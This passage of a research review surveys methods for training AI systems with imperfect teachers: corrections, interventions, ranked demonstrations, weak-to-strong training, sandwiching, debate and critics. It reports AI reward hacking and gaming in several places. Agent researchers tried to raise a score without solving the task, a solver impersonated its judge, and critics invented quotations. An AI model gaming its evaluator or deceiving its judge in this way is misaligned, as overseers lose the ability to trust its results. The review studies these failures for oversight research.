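3. The learner practises with the proxy reward, which also spreads the effect of the corrections to other situations. Where the teacher gave no correction, it treats the best action according to a slightly older copy of itself as if the teacher had recommended it. This makes the learning more stable and saves the teacher work.

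The researchers tested ICoPro on Atari games with simulated teachers, who corrected at most 1% of the learner's steps. The table shows average scores in four of the games.

| Game | Teacher | Proxy reward alone | Corrections alone (better of two methods) | Both (ICoPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
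| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |

In all seven harder games, ICoPro beat learning from the proxy reward alone, and it beat learning from corrections alone in every game except Alien, where they tied. But it outscored its teacher only in Seaquest, so the experiment is better evidence that combining two imperfect signals helps than that a learner can surpass a competent teacher. When the teacher was careless and half of the corrections were random, the learner could do much better than the teacher.

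Jiang and colleagues also collected 500 corrections from people for a simulated car on a highway, with a proxy reward that only penalised crashes. The car crashed in 22% of its drives. A policy cloned from the same corrections crashed in 41% of drives and drove more slowly.

Jiang and colleagues expect the two signals to be wrong in different situations, so that each can correct the other. This fails if both are based on the same false belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the parcel belongs at the reception desk will advise the robot to leave it there and write a reward for doing so, and no amount of practice would then reveal the mistake.

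### Proof checking

Mathematics provides the clearest current example of a score that does not depend on a teacher's judgement. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A system can learn by attempting proofs and earning a reward whenever Lean accepts one, so its teachers do not need to know how to prove the theorems.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations, so no known fast algorithm can do it. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.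 Lean can check such a proof even though no mathematician had thought of the construction.

Lean establishes that a proof is correct for the formal statement it receives, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists, but formally requires only that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so Lean would accept the proof. Checking the statement usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands both the problem and the formal language.

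### Using people only to guide exploration

A robot that has to reach a particular place can also check its own success. What it often lacks is a good idea of where to explore. Torne and colleagues use people's comparisons only for this purpose in HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), the method behind their kitchen robot:

1. People see two situations that the robot has already reached and say which is closer to the goal. From these answers, a model learns to estimate the distance f between any situation and the goal.
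2. The robot chooses a situation it has reached before, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha f}$, where α represents its trust in the estimate. It returns there and then acts at random to discover new situations.
3. The robot learns from each trip in hindsight. If it set out for the laboratory but ended up in the canteen, the trip still shows how to reach the canteen. The robot imitates trips relabelled in this way, so people's comparisons never enter its policy directly.

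In six simulated tasks, HuGE eventually did as well as a version that was always given the best place to explore from. It also did better than a method that learned a reward from comparisons and maximised it. When the researchers added errors to the comparisons, the robot took longer but still found a solution. Starting from five demonstrations, a real robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours.

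However, bad guidance can greatly slow exploration. Suppose mistaken comparisons make a dead end look 5 units closer to the goal than the right doorway. With α = 1, the robot will return to the dead end $e^5$ (about 148) times as often as to the doorway. It will eventually explore the doorway, because every situation has some chance of being selected, but a real robot may wear out before then.

Learning in hindsight also makes bad luck harder to detect. The robot records a successful trip across the ice as a way to reach the laboratory and a fall as a way to reach the icy floor, so its examples of how to reach the laboratory include no falls. HuGE protects the robot from a teacher's mistakes about the route, but its only measure of success is reaching a place.

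### Learning from when a person takes over

People who supervise a robot often take control when it is about to fail. HG-DAgger, an older method, has the robot copy what the person does next, so the result depends on the person's skill. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the decision to take over instead. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that provokes as few interventions as possible. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, while one trained with RLIF would try to avoid getting into that situation.

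The table shows how this worked with the least skilled simulated supervisors, on a scale where 100 is the score of a good expert.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | RLIF, interventions when the robot acts badly | RLIF, interventions at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

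These supervisors were poor at the tasks, but they decided when to intervene by consulting a separate estimate of how good each action was, which could be much more accurate than their own skill suggested. RLIF therefore outperformed them by relying on their judgement. When Luo and colleagues made the estimates less accurate, the learner did worse. Their theoretical guarantee has the same limit, since it ensures only that the learner does at least as well, apart from an error term, as the better of the policy the supervisor uses to act and the policy the supervisor uses to judge.

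A supervisor who does not know about the ice would therefore mislead the parcel robot. Suppose they take over whenever it turns towards the lift, which they think is a mistake, and also catch it whenever it slips on the ice. The robot then loses 1 point on each trip to the lift and an average of half a point on each trip through the short, icy corridor, so a robot that minimises interventions will choose the corridor.

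In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The participants tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, not in response to a single bad action. This is a problem for RLIF, which penalises the step just before an intervention, because that step may be no worse than the ones before it. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to earlier steps, but this requires more experience. When four people supervised the training of several methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted 8,000 and 12,000 steps. It had done much better in a test by Luo and colleagues, but with an expert user supervising. In that test, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

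People's corrections were also poor. After a typical corrective action, even a perfect robot would have needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best action. For demonstrations, it would have needed about twice as many. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task. The corrections were still useful as hints, because the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of them, depending on the participant.

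Q-OIL uses them in almost the opposite way to RLIF. Instead of penalising the step before an intervention, it adds a bonus b to the steps during which the person is in control. The robot also receives a reward for completing the task. A simple bonus would be dangerous, because the robot could learn to get into trouble so that somebody would help. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of value. One, Q_task, uses only the task reward. The other, which guides the robot's behaviour, aims for

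$$\text{reward} + b \times (1 \text{ if the person is in control, otherwise } 0) + \gamma \, Q_{\text{task}}(\text{next step}).$$

The value of the next step leaves out the bonus, so the bonus raises the value of a corrective action but not of the mistakes that led to it. As the robot improves and people intervene less, the bonus has less effect and the task reward increasingly determines what the robot learns.

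On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL succeeded 10% to 50% more often than the alternatives and required almost 30% less human effort. In a harder task, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials with Q-OIL and in none with the strongest alternative. These results depend on a correct reward for completing the task. As in HuGE, people only suggest where to explore, and something else determines whether the robot has succeeded.

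### Extrapolating from poor demonstrations

A robot may be able to work out what a person was trying to do even if the person did it badly. Inverse reinforcement learning usually misses this, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to perfect. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced an alternative called T-REX, which starts with several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1 to fit a reward that gives the better demonstrations higher returns, and then trains a policy to maximise that reward. For example, if three demonstrations of walking cover 2, 4 and 6 metres, a reward for distance explains the ranking, and a policy that walks 20 metres will score higher than any of the demonstrations.

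The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, partly trained programs provided 12 demonstrations, which were ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235. In Pong, it learned to favour long games in which neither side won clearly. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

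T-REX can outperform the demonstrator, but it still relies on someone's judgement to rank the demonstrations. It can tolerate some mistakes in that ranking. When online workers compared the demonstrations, they were right 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still did better than the demonstrator in five of eight games. But a teacher who always ranks trips across the ice above trips by lift would wrongly teach it to favour the ice.

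Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for people to supply a ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's policy and then replaces some of its actions with random ones. It assumes that the policy gets worse as more actions are replaced, and ranks the resulting behaviour accordingly. It then learns a reward from this ranking in the same way as T-REX, treating anything that becomes rarer with more noise as something the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

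Judged again by the best of three runs, D-REX did better than the best demonstration in all nine tasks except Pong. In Q\*bert, it scored 22,544, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a loophole that allows almost unlimited points. The score was genuine, but nothing in the demonstrations suggests that anybody wanted the learner to play this way.

The paper also proves when a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the true reward is the learned reward plus an error of at most ε per step, and γ is the discount factor. The learner is certain to do better if

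$$\text{best possible return} - \text{demonstrator's return} > d + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best behaviour. (The learned reward must also be a weighted sum of features with limited weights.) With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and d = 1, the demonstrator must fall short of the best return by more than 1 + 2 = 3 points. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to surpass, provided that the learner can still work out the right reward from the demonstrations.

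D-REX would fail to do so for the teacher who does not know about the ice. This teacher always demonstrates the short corridor, which is worth −8, while a robot that chose among the three routes at random would average 7. Adding noise would therefore improve the robot's performance, but D-REX assumes that noise makes performance worse, so it would learn that the ice is best. Brown and colleagues do state that the demonstrations must be better than random behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that, in more complex domains, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

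### Strong students with weak teachers

A large language model may already know more about a task than the people who label its training examples. Their labels might then be enough to show it which task they mean, even if many of the labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human teacher:

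1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling that the student could hope to reach.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

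If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. A high PGR can come from a small improvement, since a teacher at 78%, a student at 79.5% and a ceiling of 80% also give 0.75.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2. Also training it to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much weaker when the models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to RLHF. No method worked consistently in every setting.

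The student gets its extra information from earlier training on large amounts of text. If the teacher's errors follow no pattern that the student can easily represent, answering correctly may be the simplest way for the student to fit most of the labels.

### AI researchers work on the problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a large improvement found by AI agents. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Each copy could send a student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The weak teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student about 4 billion.

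Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The human researchers then tried the AI researchers' two best methods on other tasks, adjusting only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

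*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes these methods more fully. One of them, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines the teacher's label with the student's initial prediction. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A on an example where its estimated chance of being right is 60%, while the student initially gives A only a 20% chance. The odds for A are then (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375, which gives A a 27% chance of being better, so the student learns mostly from the opposite of its teacher's label.

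This works only if the student's initial opinions are informative. When the researchers tried the method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help. The method that failed on coding had a similar weakness, since it relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code. (Anthropic calls the method it tried on Sonnet 4 the most effective one, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the method with a PGR of 0.78. The one that reached 0.97 may therefore never have had a test at this scale.)

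The AI researchers also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding, one ran the programs to see which were correct. The human researchers caught and disqualified these entries. But because the AI researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could also select methods or training runs that happened to suit the test questions. The results on mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence of progress than the 0.97.

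The students never trained on correct labels, but the search for a training method depended on those labels because the server needed them to calculate the PGR. This gave the AI researchers an independent score to guide them, like the parcel robot's count of points. Nobody could build such a server for questions whose answers people cannot establish.

### When the student copies its teacher's mistakes

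Training rewards a student for matching its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis with supporting experiments, finds that the student is limited mainly by this training objective and the quality of the teacher. The teacher has to be accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Too much training on the labels also harms the student, because it begins to fit the errors. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that learns to agree with its teacher about everything loses this advantage.

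A student is more likely to copy its teacher's errors when they follow a pattern the student already knows. If the teacher does not know about the ice, a student that answers as if there were no ice will match more of the teacher's labels than one that answers correctly, so training favours the mistake.

A large language model is trained on much text by people with false beliefs, so it may be good at predicting what such people would say. It is less likely to be good at predicting a small language model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that students may be less prone to copying their teachers' errors in these experiments than when people supervise more capable systems. They add that their students were trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, so the relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out, and knowledge that no one has written down could be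 harder to reach. Testing students on labels from mistaken people would address the first concern, and Burns and colleagues suggest getting these labels from third-graders.

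## Can people be helped to judge work that they could not judge alone?

Weak-to-strong training leaves the teacher's judgement as it is and relies on the student not to copy the teacher's mistakes. Another approach is to improve that judgement. Someone who does not know about the ice could question the robot about its route, read an objection from a second robot, or listen to two robots argue. This help comes from systems that the person cannot fully check, so it might make the person more accurate or only more confident.

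### Sandwiching

To test such help, researchers need supervisors who do not know the answers and somebody else who does. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed a test of this kind from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It is known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

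1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than most people but less well than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model with the method under test. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the results.
4. The researchers improve the method and start again, until non-experts succeed at the first attempt.

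For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good and debunked research. Doctors would check the advice only at the end. A method that passed many such tests might deserve some trust on questions that no expert could check.

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, and published answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered four-option MMLU questions, which come from school, university and professional exams. Another group answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question.

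| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best of the methods tried) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. But each result comes from only four people, because the researchers removed one participant per group who had outperformed the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not have. Participants became too confident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

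### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model, for instance by asking about each option separately and looking for contradictions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. People may have used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the others.

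A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could have produced the participants' score without any skill at finding the model's mistakes. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 43 + 57/4, or about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of those questions (its accuracy when simply asked), they score 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 75.5%. The participants scored 75.4% with the model. The close match is partly luck, because a model is probably less accurate on questions that people find hard. People probably also talk for longer about hard questions, so the transcripts don't show that the conversations did any harm.

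This strategy stops helping as models improve. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the two together do no better than the model alone, and nobody catches its errors.

The story questions are better evidence of real checking. Nobody could have known the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link on these questions between the length of a conversation and success. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and then looking for them in the story. They could do this because they had the story itself, which did not depend on the model.

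*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes a first experiment with harder questions. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, exactly one of which the model had got wrong beforehand. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% after chatting with the model, which was right 75% of the time. Another group first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, and was right 73% of the time.

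People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of these 72, the model gave the right answer when they asked. In 40, they drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together, so this kind of questioning exposed about one in five of the model's errors. Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

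### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers, and an early version of GPT-4 had answered 75% of them correctly. For every question, a participant went through these steps:

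1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read the model's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. Half of the participants also read six questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.
4. They revised their estimate, did about 20 minutes of online research without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

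People with the AI-written guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The guidance group did slightly but significantly worse among the first 67 participants (72% against 74%), but there was no significant difference among the other 39.

One reason is that much of the guidance was poor. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions the model suggested for checking its 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and even among those it marked as high priority, only 55% would.

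In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe. Participants often explained that they had found nothing against the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

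Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but it may be very weak. Suppose a non-expert's research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, the probability that it is right after a search that found nothing is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 79\%.$$

A small rise in confidence would therefore be reasonable, even though some of the answers are wrong, so the rise alone does not prove that people were biased. It shows that their research rarely uncovered the model's mistakes. The comments suggest that some people did not consider how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one.

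### Why simple deference is the baseline to beat

A participant who accepted every answer without reading it would have been right 75% of the time. The actual participants spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better. A method for helping supervisors has to do better than accepting every answer, or the supervisor adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

Deference is even less useful for training than its accuracy suggests. A teacher who accepts every answer gives right and wrong ones the same score, so a learner cannot use those scores to improve.

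Many experiments use a baseline that is easier to beat, called consultancy, in which researchers assign a single adviser an answer to argue for. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers to the adviser is right only 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is right, and a judge who always defers can do much better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model.

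Their null result comes from testing two simple kinds of help on questions with two options. They did not test debates with several rounds. They think that expert judges, or people judging easier work, might show less confirmation bias, and that the result is only weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

### How debate could expose an error

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. Two AI systems of about equal ability take opposite sides. Over several rounds, each makes its case and answers the other's, and then a judge picks a winner. In training, the winner gains reward and the loser loses it, so each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

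Suppose two robots debate in front of the teacher who does not know about the ice. The first argues for the short corridor, because it takes 3 steps and the lift takes 4. The second replies that robots fall in the corridor, and points to a page in the repair log. The first claims that those falls happened elsewhere, and the second points to the line that gives the location. The teacher can now check which robot is right by reading one line. If the first robot had spoken alone, the teacher would have had no reason to open the log.

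Several things have to be true for the honest side to win:

- At least one debater knows about the error. Two robots that have never heard of the ice will not mention it.
- The disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. A dishonest debater may instead give a long argument in which every step looks plausible and the error is hard to locate.
- The judge does check, and does not simply believe the more confident speaker.
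- Real flaws persuade the judge more often than invented ones. If a debater wins 55% of the time by pointing out real flaws and 60% by inventing them, training will teach it to invent them.

Mathematical proofs that debate works usually treat human judgements as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption for a related method, in which a person checks a single system's claims over several rounds. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 20%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time, and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. But a person who misreads the evidence because of a false belief may misread it in every round, in which case the extra rounds give much less protection.

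### Debates with human judges

The largest gains come from experiments in which the debaters had read a story and the judges had not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when the experts were AI systems, partly because they quoted much less useful evidence from the story.

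Stronger AI debaters later did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people were right 88% of the time after reading AI debates and 60% of the time without help, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The experiment also used AI models as judges, and these became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive but less accurate as consultants did.

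A debater who can quote a decisive line from a hidden story gives the judge missing information, which is easier than correcting a false belief. Two later experiments are closer to the case of the icy corridor. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

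| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues' results show that consultancy fails because the consultant can persuade judges of falsehoods as well as truths. Consultants arguing for the truth corrected the judge in 75% of sessions where the judge was initially wrong, while those arguing for a falsehood misled the judge in 51% of sessions where the judge was initially right. Their help was therefore about as likely to mislead as to inform. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all consultancy sessions, but in only 9% of debates.

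The 16-point improvement that Carro and colleagues found is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group started well below chance. The percentages correspond to a group of about 90 people, and at that size its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident members. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made no difference.

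Both experiments show that people can use opposing arguments to correct some false beliefs. But they compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time, so they do not show that people who hear a debate do better than people who trust a system that is usually right.

### Debates with AI models as judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the harder comparison, between open consultancy and debate, but all of their judges were AI models. In both setups, a strong model, the proposer, answered a question and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In debate, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic before the judge decided, and could agree or disagree with the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could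 check.

The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that simply defers to the system scores badly on this measure. For example, accepting every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time gives an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked the answer itself, without a critic | Judge checked the answer itself, with a critic |
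|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points.)

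Debate helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The experiment also cannot show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more, because the two always occurred together.

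Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. The critic's independence mattered more than the extra computing power. In the coding tasks, a second adviser who defended its own answer helped much less than a critic did.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, with less success. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that just missed statistical significance), and none of three small open models improved significantly. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the large gains with hidden stories.

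### Critics that find errors and critics that invent them

A critique, in which one system points out possible flaws in another's work, is less demanding for the judge than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes described problems that did not exist. In their three successful pairs, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right answers it rejected about the same. When these critics erred, they mostly approved wrong answers.

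Training a critic can make a weaker judge harder to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its accuracy later fell as its reward rose. In a second version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and was rewarded more in that role when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed high. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

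The critic earned its reward for winning, whether or not the solution was right. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved the weaker judge's verdicts but not the stronger judge's. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. A limit that short can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

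False alarms, like mistakes in an answer key, matter more as the learner improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the learner gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, the critic raises 8 justified objections and 9 false ones. If the learner gets only 2 wrong, those numbers become about 1.6 and 9.8. A judge who cannot tell which objections are justified might reasonably start to ignore the critic, and would then miss the remaining errors.

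A judge can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Counting correct verdicts would record this as a success, and in training it would reward the critic for inventing a flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. A critic has to say whether a solution is flawed and identify the error that the expert found. One set of programming examples consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict but misidentify the error. Models' performance varied widely, so future experiments can use weaker models to judge stronger ones.

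### Breaking the work into smaller choices

A person who cannot judge a large piece of work may be able to judge its parts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification. The system divides the project into a tree of small decisions, such as how to display a list of recipes. For each decision, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system records the preference, revises the remaining questions to fit it, and finally writes the specification.

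The researchers started from specifications of 37 real websites and measured success by counting how many of the original requirements the new document met. With GPT-5, the share rose from 50% after an ordinary conversation to 67% with the tree of choices. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 36% to 55%, a relative gain of 54%, which is the paper's headline figure. But Gemini met 46% of the requirements when it wrote the document without asking anything, so the relative gain over no conversation was about 19%.

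An AI model played the users in these tests, and another model scored the documents. The test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and 10 cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but a test on one person cannot show how well the method works for others.

The study also involved only users who knew, or had in front of them, what the website should do, and the method helped them express it. Small choices help less when someone has a false belief. The teacher who does not know about the ice would choose the short corridor, and the system would build the rest of the plan around that mistake. Zhou and colleagues warn that early misunderstandings can accumulate in this way. Dividing a plan into parts can also hide an error, since each part may look sensible even when the parts do not work together.

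### When the system is far more capable than its judge

As systems become more capable, they should get better at finding each other's mistakes but also at hiding their own, while the judge's ability to check a claim may not improve at all. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), in which all the judges were AI models, found some evidence that stronger debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. It also warned that training on verdicts from consultancy could amplify the consultant's errors. Carro and colleagues, summarising that study, say that when debaters had no information hidden from the judges, debate could make judges less accurate if those judges were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model as them. Debate may therefore help most when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge.

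Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measure ability with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A chess player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 points out of 11. With a gap that large, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, including finding hidden flaws in computer code. All four chances fell further as the overseen system became stronger. The games were between AI systems, so the estimates are a poor guide to the exact odds for human supervisors, but a similar downward trend is plausible for people.

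Engels and colleagues also analyse a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks. If each check works 90% of the time and failures are independent, five checks in a row will all work only 59% of the time.

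## What remains when neither a person nor an outside check can settle the answer?

The teacher who hears two robots debate the icy corridor can settle the matter by reading one line of the repair log. But no record, proof checker or quick test can show whether a research plan is sound, or whether a set of experiments proves that a new AI system is safe to release. Even experts judge such questions poorly, and the outcome may become clear too late to help.

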